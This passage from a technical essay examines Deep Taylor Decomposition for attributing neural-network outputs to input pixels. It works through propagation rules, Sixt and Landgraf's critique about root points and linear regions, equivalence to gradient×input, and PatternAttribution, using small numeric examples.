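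For both versions of DTD, Montavon et al. used the z-plus rule in the upper layer and the z-B rule for the pixels. They trained the min-max model alongside the network, using the relevances from the z-plus rule as its targets. They also computed heatmaps by sensitivity analysis and by a Taylor expansion at the nearest root.

Montavon and colleagues show the heatmaps for 12 test images and judge them by eye. All four methods put most of the relevance on the target digit. Sensitivity analysis also marked the empty border and the distractor, and the nearest-root method marked parts of the distractor. The heatmaps from the two DTD methods were less affected by the distractor and spread the relevance more evenly over the target digit. The first version of the paper adds that these heatmaps resembled those from the one-layer network.

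A plot of total relevance against the output showed that the min-max model was nearly conservative, with small deviations caused by its prediction errors. The training-free model was fully conservative, which follows from its formulas.

The min-max and training-free heatmaps were of similar quality, which Montavon and colleagues take to suggest that treating $c_k$ and $d_k$ as constants also works empirically. But the experiment is a weak test of this, because the network used sum-pooling, so $c_k$ was exactly 1 and only $d_k$ was approximated. The network also had only two layers, so they applied the approximation once, whereas in a deeper network each approximation would build on earlier ones. The min-max model is itself an inexact standard of comparison, since it assumes that the bias $a_j$ is constant. A more direct test would have computed how much $d_k$ changes between an image and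 the root points.

### Heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet

With the training-free model, Montavon and colleagues could explain large networks that others had already trained. They applied it to CaffeNet and GoogleNet without changing either network, using the z-B rule for the first convolution and the z-plus rule for all higher layers. The input images were photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. Searching for the nearest root would have taken too much computation in networks this large, so they compared the results only with sensitivity analysis.

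Montavon and colleagues again judged the heatmaps by eye. Relevance appeared on a shark's dorsal fin and a cat's head, but not on the horizontal lines above the cat. In a picture of two frogs, DTD marked both, while sensitivity analysis gave more importance to the one on the left. The first version of the paper has more examples, including the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle. It also shows less successful cases, such as overlapping sheep on a background of the same colour and a scooter in a busy street, where they report that a significant amount of relevance went to the background. They suggest that such scenes are difficult for the network as well as the method.

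The two networks' heatmaps were very similar, although GoogleNet's had finer resolution and highlighted the V-shaped nose of a sheep in a cluttered scene. A close-up of a volcano's outline showed relevance on both sides of the edge, which makes sense because detecting an edge requires both sides. The close-up also showed a grid pattern from the first convolution, which moves across the image in steps of four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogleNet.

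Montavon and colleagues interpret the similarity as evidence that the method works independently of the architecture, and the finer resolution as a sign of GoogleNet's greater accuracy. Both readings are plausible, but a method that mostly traced the outlines of prominent objects would also produce similar heatmaps for two different networks. Montavon and colleagues did not measure the heatmaps' quality and refer to a separate study for a quantitative comparison of similar methods.

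In the supplement to the first version, Montavon and colleagues also compare DTD with LRP, whose parameters they set by hand. DTD's heatmaps looked much the same in every setting, while the best LRP parameters varied, which supports their claim that DTD needs no tuning. For example, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well for CaffeNet, but its heatmaps were too sparse for GoogleNet and contained much negative relevance for MNIST. However, they found LRP's heatmaps sharper, with less of the grid pattern and very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left explaining why LRP did better in these respects to future work.

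### Positive biases and normalization layers

Some biases in CaffeNet and GoogleNet are positive, which the derivation of the z-plus rule does not allow. With a bias of +1, the example neuron's weighted sum is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 at (0, 0.5, 0), the end of the z-plus segment, so the segment contains no root.

Montavon and colleagues fix this by treating each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives relevance. For z-plus, this adds an input with a value of 1 and a weight of $b_j$, and the added input shrinks along with the excitatory inputs. In the example, the root is then at about (0.14, 0.5, 0.07), with the added input at 0.14. No image can produce this point, because the added input is 1 for every image. The formula holds again, but the root is no longer required to be admissible, which was the reason for choosing z-plus.

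The repaired z-plus rule was not new either. It is identical to LRP's alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, in the form Montavon and colleagues give in their supplement, where the denominator already includes the positive part of the bias.

In a deep network, the relevance lost to biases adds up. If each of eight layers lost 10% of its relevance to biases, the heatmap would sum to only 43% of the output. Samek and colleagues therefore describe conservation as approximate in practice. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend forcing biases to be zero or negative during training and using sum-pooling or average-pooling rather than max-pooling. These choices bring the network closer to the theory, but they don't help explain a network that has already been trained.

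The other departure concerns normalization layers, which rescale activations. Montavon and colleagues skipped these layers during the backward pass, so each neuron's relevance passed through unchanged. This conserves relevance, but they did not derive it from a Taylor expansion. If a layer divides each activation by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' activations, those neighbours have an inhibitory effect, which the heatmap omits when the layer is skipped. The tutorial mentions an alternative by Binder and colleagues, who expand the normalization function itself and report somewhat more selective heatmaps.

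## Whether the expansions are valid at the chosen root points

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the data point. Sixt and Landgraf argue that DTD's root points often lie outside the input's linear region, so Taylor's theorem does not justify the relevances. Their argument is much stronger for deep networks than for networks with one hidden layer.

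### Linear regions under recursion

Sixt and Landgraf state in their Proposition 1 that recursion cannot enlarge the region of valid roots. The region in which a layer's relevance function is linear always lies inside the linear region of the network above that layer. This is their reply to one argument for expanding neuron by neuron, which was that a small function might have a root close to the data point.

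They prove this by induction from the output, where the relevance is the network's output, so the two regions are the same. Each step down adds a layer, and a valid root must still be valid for every layer above it. A shorter argument also works if relevance is conserved. The relevances of a layer then sum to the output, so the output has a constant gradient wherever all of them do.

The relevance of a single neuron, however, can be linear over a larger region than the network. Consider two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose activations add up to the output:

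$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2$$

While both neurons are active, the output is $3x_1$. At the input (1, 1.5), their activations are 0.5 and 2.5. The w-squared rule expands $h_2$ at its nearest root, (−0.25, 0.25), which is outside the input's linear region because $h_1$ is inactive there. But $h_2$ does not depend on $h_1$, and it equals $x_1 + x_2$ everywhere between the input and the root, so the expansion is exact. Its two first-order terms are both 1.25, and they sum to 2.5. For a network with one hidden layer, requiring every root to lie in the input's linear region is therefore too strict.

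In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above, so it can have a kink before the neuron itself becomes inactive. In the earlier example of an upper neuron $\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, the first hidden neuron's true relevance was $\max(0,\ x_1 - 1)$ for fixed $x_2$, but the relevance model placed the root at $x_1 = 0$. The true relevance has zero slope there, so its first-order term is 0 and the neuron's whole relevance of 1 is left in the remainder. DTD gets the correct total only because it takes both the root and the slope from the relevance model. The objection is therefore right in this case, because the root is not a valid expansion point for the relevance that the upper layers assigned.

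### Negative biases and the origin

Montavon and colleagues require biases to be zero or negative so that the origin is a root. Sixt and Landgraf object with a counterexample in which every bias is −1. At the origin, the output and the gradient are both zero. Any input with a positive output must have a nonzero gradient, so it belongs to a different linear region from the origin. The origin is therefore not a valid root by Sixt and Landgraf's standard.

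With one input, the counterexample becomes $\max(0,\ x - 1)$. At $x = 3$ the output is 2, and an expansion at the origin gives a first-order term of 0 × 3 = 0. But DTD uses the origin only to guarantee that a search toward it from $x = 3$ will find a root, and it expands at the first root it reaches, $x = 1$. With the slope from the active side, the first-order term there is 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, which is exact.

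Sixt and Landgraf also take the slope from the active side, so their counterexample refutes an expansion at the origin but not the expansion of a single neuron at its own threshold.

The counterexample matters more for a single expansion of the whole network. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling an input towards zero keeps it in the same linear region, so the origin is a root on the boundary of every region. If the first layer's biases are all strictly negative, every first-layer neuron is inactive in a region around the origin, and the gradient must change somewhere on any path from an input with a positive output to the origin. Constraining biases to be non-positive gives the network a root, but that root borders every linear region only if the biases are zero.

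### Fixed roots and gradient×input

Suppose that a root satisfies the linear-region condition and does not move when the input changes slightly. Proposition 2 states that the whole recursion then reduces to a single expansion with the network's ordinary gradient:

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

The term $R(\tilde{x})$ is the relevance remaining at the root. If the root is the origin and nothing remains there, the result is gradient×input.

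The proof works down from the output neuron, whose relevance is $f$. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron $j$ in some layer changes with its activation at the rate $\partial f / \partial x_j$. Its slope with respect to an activation $x_i$ in the layer below is then $w_{ij}$ times this rate if neuron $j$ is active. The slope is the same at the root as at the data point because both are in one linear region. If all neurons in the layer share a root $\tilde{x}$ with no relevance left over, adding up the first-order terms gives

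$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ij}\, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

by the chain rule. Since $\tilde{x}_i$ is fixed, $R_i$ changes with $x_i$ at the rate $\partial f / \partial x_i$, so the argument can continue in the next layer down. The hidden layers' roots drop out because differentiating a constant gives zero. Only the root in the input layer affects the final scores.

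The z rule is known to be equivalent to gradient×input, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) also states this for networks with only ReLU activations. The proposition extends the equivalence to every choice of fixed roots.

However, the formula contains one root for the whole input layer, while DTD uses a separate root for each neuron. This difference matters in the two-neuron network. At $x = (1, 1)$, the activations are 1 and 2, and the output is 3. Both neurons are exactly at their thresholds only at the origin. Expanding both there gives relevances of (2, −1) from the first neuron and (1, 1) from the second. The total is (3, 0), the same as gradient×input.

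The z-plus rule instead uses the root (0.5, 1) for the first neuron and the origin for the second. Suppose we keep both roots fixed while the input changes slightly. The relevances are then

$$R_1 = 2(x_1 - 0.5) + x_1 = 3x_1 - 1, \qquad R_2 = -(x_2 - 1) + x_2 = 1$$

The relevances still sum to $3x_1$, and they change with the inputs at rates 3 and 0, which match the gradient. But at (1, 1) they are 2 and 1. No single root in the proposition's formula can produce these scores, because the second input's gradient is zero, so its relevance would be 0 instead of 1. With separate fixed roots, each input's relevance equals gradient×input minus a constant, so the relevances are exactly gradient×input only if those constants are zero.

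Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots a natural choice. A user could search for a root once in each linear region and reuse it for every input there, or pick the root with the lowest network output. The theory doesn't require the root to change continuously, so it could jump at the border between two regions. They conclude that DTD can reduce to the gradient even though it was meant to be more stable.

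However, the derived rules' roots generally change with the input. Under the z-plus rule, the first neuron's root is $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$, which moves whenever the second input changes. The relevances are $3x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2$. If the input shifts parallel to the neuron's threshold line, the w-squared root shifts by the same amount. The z rule has a fixed root, the origin, only if the bias is zero. Sixt and Landgraf treat moving roots separately and argue that such roots can justify any explanation.

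A summary of the paper in ORCHID's *DTD critique* (2024) says that DTD "is actually equivalent to the input x gradient explanation method". This claim is false without the condition on the roots, as the z-plus scores of 2 and 1 show.

### What the different scores measure

Near (1, 1), the two-neuron network computes $3x_1$, so a small change in the second input does not change the output. The z-plus rule still assigns that input a third of the relevance.

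| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input and the z rule | 3 | 0 |
| z-plus | 2 | 1 |
| w-squared | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values with a baseline of zero | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient×input measures how the output responds to small changes in an input, multiplied by the input's value. The second input, $x_2$, excites one neuron exactly as much as it inhibits the other, so the effects cancel. They cancel only locally, because once $x_2$ exceeds 2, the first neuron is inactive and every further increase raises the output.

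An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched on from zero, taken over both orders. The output is 0 with neither input, 3 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 3 with both. The second input adds 1 if it is switched on before the other and nothing if it is switched on after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The first input adds 3 if it is switched on before the other and 2 if after, so its value is 2.5.

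The z-plus rule redistributes each neuron's relevance separately. The second neuron has an activation of 2, half of which comes from each input. The first neuron has an activation of 1, all of which goes to the first input. The second input therefore receives positive relevance for exciting one neuron but no negative relevance for inhibiting the other. That inhibition instead lowers the first input's score, since without it the first neuron would have had a relevance of 2 to pass down. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves more generally that the score Deep Taylor's rule assigns to an excitatory input also contains a share of the effects of the inhibitory ones.

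The w-squared rule compares each neuron's input with its root, the nearest point where the neuron is inactive. The first neuron's root is (0.6, 1.2). The second input is lower than its value there, which gives it a relevance of 0.2. The second neuron's root is the origin, which adds 1 to each input's relevance.

The first row is the right one for judging whether a slight change to the second pixel would change the classification. The z-plus scores are more informative about which inputs excited the hidden neurons, although they are little help in determining whether that excitation affected the output. Checking whether the expansions are valid cannot settle which question to ask, because at this input all the roots used by the z, z-plus and w-squared rules lie on the edge of the input's linear region, and every expansion is exact.

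### The root-location experiment

Sixt and Landgraf built a small network to see where DTD's roots lie in a deeper network. It had ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLUs each. They chose the weights at random, kept the biases non-positive and did not train the network. They considered this sufficient because they needed only one counterexample to disprove a claim. They then drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and computed explicit roots for the z rule, the w-squared rule, the z-plus rule and the gamma rule.

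The gamma rule is a later LRP rule that gives positive weights more influence, and the parameter $\gamma$ sets how much more. At $\gamma = 1$, the search for a root reduces excitatory inputs twice as fast as inhibitory ones.

For each root, they compared the network's gradient there with its gradient at the input. If all roots were in the input's linear region, the gradients would always match. Under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the gradients matched in 38.70% of cases, and all the other rules fell short of 100%. Two separate regions can have the same gradient, so the true percentage of roots in the input's region could be lower.

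Sixt and Landgraf also counted roots at which the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, which happened in 13.85% of cases for the gamma rule. They say that these roots, at least, cannot explain the output. In DTD, however, a root only has to remove one neuron's relevance. In the two-neuron network, raising the second input from 1 to 2 makes the first neuron inactive but increases the second neuron's activation from 2 to 3, so the output is still 3. The point (1, 2) is a valid root for the first neuron, although it would be a strange point of comparison for the whole network.

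The low rate of matching gradients is hard to interpret because a correct root lies exactly on a neuron's threshold, where automatic differentiation usually sets a ReLU's slope to zero. For the neuron $\max(0,\ x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, a program would find a slope of 1 at the input and 0 at the root, and count a mismatch even though the expansion with the active slope is exact. Rounding can also put the calculated root slightly on either side of the threshold. Unless the program corrects for these effects, some mismatches come only from the neuron being expanded.

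The published pseudocode has a second problem. To find how far to move, it divides the neuron's relevance by $\sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, whereas the formula in the paper's text divides the neuron's activation. Relevance and activation are equal in a network with one hidden layer, but usually not in a deeper one. For the earlier example neuron, with inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), weights (2, −1, 1), bias −0.5, activation 1.5 and an assumed relevance of 4.5, the z-plus direction is (1, 0, 0.5), so the divisor is 2.5.

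| | Formula in the text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Step length | 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 | 4.5/2.5 = 1.8 |
| Root | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | (−0.8, 0.5, −0.4) |
| Weighted sum at the root | 0 | −3 |

The pseudocode's point is not on the threshold, and two of its coordinates are negative, which is impossible for ReLU activations. If a neuron's relevance is smaller than its activation, the search instead stops too early.

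Sixt and Landgraf checked their program against Captum, a library of attribution methods, and found differences below $10^{-8}$. That check could not have revealed this error, because multiplying the longer steps by the original weights still gives the correct z-plus relevances, which are (3.6, 0, 0.9) for a neuron with relevance 4.5. If the program followed the pseudocode, the percentages were computed at points other than the roots in the derivation, and the true rate of matching gradients could be higher or lower.

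The experiment also counts every difference in gradient equally, however small, so it does not measure how much the relevances would change. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more linear regions. This is plausible, but training also affects the regions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined properties such as the largest ball that fits inside a region, and found that different training algorithms led to completely different regions at similar accuracy. A percentage from one random network is therefore weak evidence about any particular trained classifier.

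The example with the true relevance $\max(0,\ x_1 - 1)$ is better evidence for the objection because we can calculate both the correct root and the root that DTD uses. It proves that the roots can be invalid in a deep network, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Smooth activations

Sixt and Landgraf considered avoiding the linear-region problem by replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, but rejected this option. Without the ReLU's kink, the function is not divided into linear regions, and a Taylor expansion with enough terms can allow roots further from the data point. However, a good approximation may need an unreasonable number of terms, and their Proposition 4 states that each recursive step introduces a higher-order derivative.

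The reason is that a relevance already contains a slope. Suppose that one neuron with activation $a$ has the relevance

$$R(a) = g'(\tilde{a})\,(a - \tilde{a})$$

where $g$ is the function that DTD expanded in the layer above. To pass this relevance further down, DTD has to differentiate it. If the root $\tilde{a}$ moves with $a$, the slope $g'(\tilde{a})$ changes as well, and its rate of change contains the second derivative $g''$. One layer further down, the derivative of that expression contains the third derivative, and a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say that it is unclear how such chains behave.

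The omitted terms can be large near the threshold, where DTD looks for roots. The softplus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$ approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows, but its second derivative at zero is $\beta/4$, which is 2.5 at $\beta = 10$ and 25 at $\beta = 100$. Making the function closer to a ReLU therefore makes the omitted terms larger near the threshold. Softplus is also positive everywhere, so it has no root unless one shifts it downwards.

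If the roots are fixed, $g'(\tilde{a})$ is a constant and the higher derivatives don't appear. The training-free relevance model also avoids them, because it replaces the relevance with a multiple of the neuron's activation before differentiating. Proposition 4 is therefore an obstacle to an exact recursion with moving roots, but not to computing the usual propagation rules in a smooth network.

### The relevance model as a defence

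Defenders of DTD could reply that the roots need only be valid for the relevance model. Montavon and colleagues derive their deep-network rules by expanding that model, in which each neuron is a ReLU multiplied by a constant. Expanding at a root on the neuron's threshold is therefore exact, however many of the network's other linear regions lie between the input and the root. On this view, comparing the whole network's gradients tests a condition that the derivation does not require.

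This keeps the expansion valid, but the heatmap then explains the relevance model rather than the network. Taylor's theorem cannot connect the two, because an expansion compares two points and the model is guaranteed to match the true relevance at only one of them. In the earlier network whose output reduced to $u_1$, the true relevance and the model both had exact expansions, but only the model's expansion assigned relevance to the input that had no effect.

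The defence can still work if the relevance model stays close to the true relevance all the way from the data point to the root. One could test this by recomputing the relevance from the layers above at several points along the search direction and comparing it with the model.

Montavon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the critique. Sixt (2024) repeats its conclusion in a thesis that DTD is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient×input. Other researchers have continued to use the Taylor interpretation without adding a linear-region condition. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) calls for a root that allows the relevance to be fully redistributed and that respects the input domain, such as 0 to 255 for pixels. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) still describes LRP as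 a sequence of first-order Taylor approximations, one per layer. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the root point and the redistribution of the bias as design choices, and notes that earlier methods typically set the slope of an activation function to 1 to conserve relevance.

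## How far the theory determines the rule

Montavon and colleagues admit that consistency alone allows a uniform heatmap, or one with all the relevance on the first pixel, so the Taylor expansion has to exclude such heatmaps. They call the root point the expansion's "one free variable", and the strength of the theory depends on how freely the root point can be chosen.

### A root point for every conservative split

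For a single neuron, the freedom is complete. Take an active neuron whose relevance $R$ equals its activation and whose weights $w_i$ are all nonzero. Choose any numbers $r_i$ that sum to $R$, and define the point

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \frac{r_i}{w_i}$$

The weighted sum at this point is

$$\sum_i w_i \tilde{x}_i + b = \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big) - \sum_i r_i = R - R = 0$$

so the point is a root. The first-order term for input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = r_i$, the number chosen at the start. Every conservative split therefore has a root point that produces it, and the expansion there is exact.

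Each root on the neuron's threshold gives exactly one split, and the root can be calculated from the split. Deriving a split from a root therefore supports the split only if there is an independent reason to choose that root.

Both uninformative splits have a root point in the example neuron, which has inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), weights (2, −1, 1), bias −0.5 and a relevance of 1.5. Expanding at (0.75, 1, 0), where the weighted sum is 1.5 − 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, gives each input 0.5. Expanding at (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) gives all the relevance to the first input.

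The only exception is an input with zero weight, which gets no relevance whichever root is chosen because its slope is zero. The relevance model for deep networks, which multiplies the neuron by a constant $C$, doesn't reduce the freedom, because the same argument applies with $C w_i$ in place of $w_i$.

The result extends to whole heatmaps if every first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight for every pixel. Suppose a heatmap sums to the output, and $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s fraction of the total. If each first-layer neuron $j$ passes $p_i R_j$ to pixel $i$ and the layers above conserve relevance, the method produces that heatmap. Someone could draw a face, rescale its pixel values to sum to the score for "cat", and calculate roots for the neurons that make the method produce the drawing. The choice of heatmaps is narrower in a convolutional network, because a first-layer neuron has nonzero weights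 only in a small patch of the image and can pass relevance only to pixels in that patch.

Kindermans and colleagues had already pointed out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) that infinitely many DTD rules are possible. They took a random vector not orthogonal to the weights, rescaled it so that its weighted sum matched the neuron's output, and noted that it met every condition for an estimate of the signal.

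### What the input domain excludes

Montavon and colleagues restrict this freedom by requiring the root to lie in the input domain. For non-negative inputs, the condition $\tilde{x}_i \ge 0$ limits the relevances as follows:

$$r_i \le x_i w_i \ \text{ if } w_i > 0, \qquad r_i \ge x_i w_i \ \text{ if } w_i < 0$$

An excitatory input can receive at most the product of its value and its weight as relevance. For an inhibitory input, that product is zero or negative, so the condition limits how negative its relevance can be but allows any positive relevance.

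For the example neuron, the limits are 2 for the first input and 0.5 for the third. The first limit has no effect on consistent splits, because there is only 1.5 to distribute. Requiring a non-negative root therefore excludes only the consistent splits that give the third input more than 0.5. The consistent splits form a triangle, since they consist of three non-negative numbers with a fixed sum, and 5/9 of its area remains. All the splits in this table have non-negative roots:

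| Split | Relevances | Root |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus | (1.2, 0, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) |
| w-squared (nearest root) | (1, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) |
| z-B with bounds 0 and 10 | (0.25, 1.19, 0.06) | (0.88, 1.69, 0.44) |
| Uniform | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 1, 0) |
| Everything to the first input | (1.5, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Everything to the inhibitory input | (0, 1.5, 0) | (1, 2, 0.5) |

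The last split assigns all of the neuron's relevance to the second input, the only one that inhibits it. Its root point changes only that input, raising it from 0.5 to 2, which is enough to switch the neuron off.

Even the derived rules can disagree about the same neuron, as the z-B split shows. Suppose the activations feeding the neuron never exceed 10. The derivation of the z-B rule then applies with bounds of 0 and 10, as does the derivation of the z-plus rule, whose search segment stays within those bounds. The z-B rule assigns 79% of the relevance to the inhibitory input, while the z-plus rule assigns that input none.

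Raising the upper bound makes the disagreement worse. The box gets closer to the set of all non-negative inputs, for which Montavon and colleagues derived the z-plus rule, but the z-B rule assigns a larger share of the relevance to the inhibitory input because that input is further from its upper bound.

Tighter bounds exclude more splits. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the inhibitory input can rise by at most 0.5, so it can receive at most 0.5. Only 2/9 of the consistent splits then have an admissible root. In general, an admissible root can give input $i$ at most the z-B rule's $q_{ij}$, which is the fall in the weighted sum when that input alone moves to its end value. The z-B rule gives every input the same fraction of this maximum, which is 1/8 in the example with bounds of 0 and 10. The domain determines the maxima, but the fractions are equal because of the choice to move in a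 straight line towards the end point.

No admissible root can give positive relevance to a pure black pixel with a positive weight, or to a pure white pixel with a negative weight. In high-contrast images such as handwritten digits, the domain therefore excludes many ways of dividing each neuron's relevance among the pixels. In the hidden layers, the domain rules out positive relevance only for inputs with zero activation and a positive weight.

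Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the input domain is not a sufficient criterion for choosing a root point because it does not lead to a unique one. The example neuron confirms this. They also conclude that there is no principled way to choose root points, but this doesn't follow from the failure of one criterion.

### The nearest admissible root

Montavon and colleagues also said that a good root should differ as little as possible from the data point. For a single neuron, this criterion would determine the rule. The admissible roots form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them contains only admissible roots, so exactly one is nearest to the data point in Euclidean distance.

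They write that finding this root can be difficult in general. For one ReLU neuron with separate bounds on each input, however, it only requires searching for one number $\lambda$. Each input moves from $x_i$ towards $x_i - \lambda w_i$, stopping if it reaches a bound, and $\lambda$ increases until the neuron becomes inactive. If the third input of the example neuron is 0, the neuron's activation is 1 and the search ends at $\lambda = 0.2$. The root is (0.6, 0.7, 0), and the relevances are (0.8, 0.2, 0). The w-squared rule would have moved the third input below zero, and the z-plus rule gives relevances of (1, 0, 0).

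This rule is consistent, because no input moves in a direction that raises the output, and its root is always admissible. It therefore follows more plausibly than z-plus from the original definition of a good root. The advantage of the z-plus rule is a simple formula that needs no search.

The meaning of "nearest" is also open, since Montavon and colleagues ask only for a root that is close under some distance metric. Three common ways to measure distance give different results for the example neuron:

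| Distance to minimise | Root | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Largest single change | (0.625, 0.875, 0.125) | (0.75, 0.375, 0.375) |

Minimising the sum of the changes gives all the relevance to the input with the largest weight, because changing that input switches the neuron off with the smallest total change. Minimising the largest change divides relevance in proportion to the absolute weights. All three roots are non-negative, so the input domain gives no reason to choose one of these distances over another.

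### Root points that move with the input

The full recursion gives the user another kind of freedom (Sixt and Landgraf, Proposition 3), because a neuron's root may depend on the input. When DTD expands that neuron's relevance in the next layer down, it has to differentiate the relevance, and the derivative includes how the root changes with the input.

Suppose that neuron $j$ receives its relevance from neurons $k$ in the layer above:

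$$R_j = \sum_k s_{jk}\,\big(x_j - \tilde{x}_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the slope of $R_k$ with respect to $x_j$ at the root, and it is constant within a linear region. To pass $R_j$ on to neuron $i$ below, DTD needs the derivative

$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k s_{jk}\left(\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \tilde{x}_j^{(k)}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the usual one from backpropagation. The second is the rate at which the root moves as $x_i$ changes. The second term is zero if the roots are fixed, which is the case that led to gradient×input. If the roots move, the user can change the derivative by changing how they move.

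For example, let two hidden neurons copy one input each, so that $x_1 = u_1$ and $x_2 = u_2$ for positive inputs, and let the output be $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Compare two choices of root for the output neuron:

| | Fixed root | Moving root |
|---|---|---|
| Root | (0.5, 0.5) | $(0.5\,x_1,\ 1 - 0.5\,x_1)$ |
| Root at the input (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
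| Relevance of the first hidden neuron | $x_1 - 0.5$ | $0.5\,x_1$ |
| Relevance of the second hidden neuron | $x_2 - 0.5$ | $x_2 + 0.5\,x_1 - 1$ |
| Their values at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two choices coincide at this input, and the hidden neurons have the same relevances. But with the moving root, the second hidden neuron's relevance also depends on $x_1$. One root of this relevance function is the input (0, 1). Expanding there gives 0.5 to the first input and nothing to the second, even though the second hidden neuron has no connection to the first input. The first hidden neuron also passes its 0.5 to the first input, so the heatmap is (1, 0), whereas with the fixed root it is (0.5, 0.5).

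All the roots in this example are non-negative, and every expansion is exact. The moving root must stay on the output neuron's threshold, so moving it cannot change the total relevance. The move lowers the slope of the first neuron's relevance with respect to $x_1$ by 0.5 and raises the slope of the second neuron's by the same amount.

The propagation rules in use don't have this extra freedom. They rely on the training-free relevance model, which replaces the second neuron's relevance with a constant times its own activation. That function depends only on the second input, so all of the neuron's relevance goes to that input. The user can still choose a root for each neuron, but how that root would move no longer affects the layer below.

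### The claim that DTD can justify any explanation

Sixt and Landgraf infer from Proposition 3 that one could justify any explanation, and they call such a theory "clearly insufficient". The proposition is weaker than this, because it gives a formula that includes the root's movement but doesn't show how to find suitable roots for a given heatmap. The one-neuron proof does show how to find them for any heatmap that sums to the output of a fully connected network. How much of the claim holds depends on the conditions one imposes.

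If relevance does not have to be zero at the reference point, the heatmap does not have to sum to the output. Sixt and Landgraf note that Taylor's theorem is valid for any reference point at which the neuron is active. At such a point, part of the relevance stays in the constant term, as it does in sensitivity analysis. Requiring the reference point to be a root fixes the sum, and if the root must also be admissible, this limits what relevance individual inputs can receive.

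A stricter condition requires one rule to give an admissible root for every possible input. Otherwise, someone could choose a different root for each image to get the heatmap they wanted. When inputs are restricted to non-negative values, this condition excludes the uniform rule. At the input (1, 0.5, 0), the example neuron's activation is 1, so the rule would give the third input a relevance of 1/3, which requires a root with $\tilde{x}_3 = -1/3$. Giving all the relevance to the first input fails when that input is zero and the third keeps the neuron active. More generally, no rule can give an excitatory input a fixed positive share if another input can activate the neuron on its own.

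The input domain is therefore more useful than the single example suggests. When applied to every input, it excludes the two heatmaps that consistency could not, at least if the inputs in question are excitatory. It also excludes the w-squared rule in the hidden layers.

However, a rule that assigns all the relevance to an inhibitory input satisfies the non-negativity constraint. For the example neuron, the root is $(x_1,\ x_2 + R,\ x_3)$, which is non-negative for every non-negative input. Upper bounds on the inputs exclude this rule too, because the inhibitory input may already be at its maximum.

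One could also require that inhibitory inputs receive nothing, as under the z-plus rule. This leaves only one possible split when the bias and every inhibitory input are zero. The neuron's activation then equals the sum of its positive products $x_i w_i$. Each excitatory input can receive at most its own product, so each must receive exactly that amount, as the z-plus rule prescribes.

Other rules are possible once there is some inhibition or a negative bias. The z-plus rule lowers every positive product by the same percentage until the neuron becomes inactive. Another rule lowers every positive product by the same amount, stopping at zero. For the example neuron's original inputs, the positive products are 2 and 0.5, and lowering the first by 1 and the second by 0.5 makes the neuron inactive. The relevances are then (1, 0, 0.5), instead of (1.2, 0, 0.3) under the z-plus rule, and the root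 is (0.5, 0.5, 0). This rule is also consistent, its relevances change continuously with the input, and its root is always admissible.

With all these conditions, the theory can no longer justify every possible explanation. But choosing the same percentage over the same amount still needs an argument, and neither Taylor's theorem nor the input domain provides one.

### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution, the method that Kindermans and colleagues proposed in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, uses data to choose the root. They turned their idea that the root should be the distractor into a measurable criterion. If the root contains only distractor, nobody should be able to predict the neuron's output $y$ from it. They therefore fit a linear regression that predicts $y$ from the root, and score the method for choosing roots by

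$$\rho = 1 - \max_v\ \text{corr}\Big(y,\ \sum_i v_i \tilde{x}_i\Big)$$

where $v$ contains the coefficients of the regression. A score of 1 means that the roots contain no linear information about the output.

The simplest solution uses the covariance between each input and the output:

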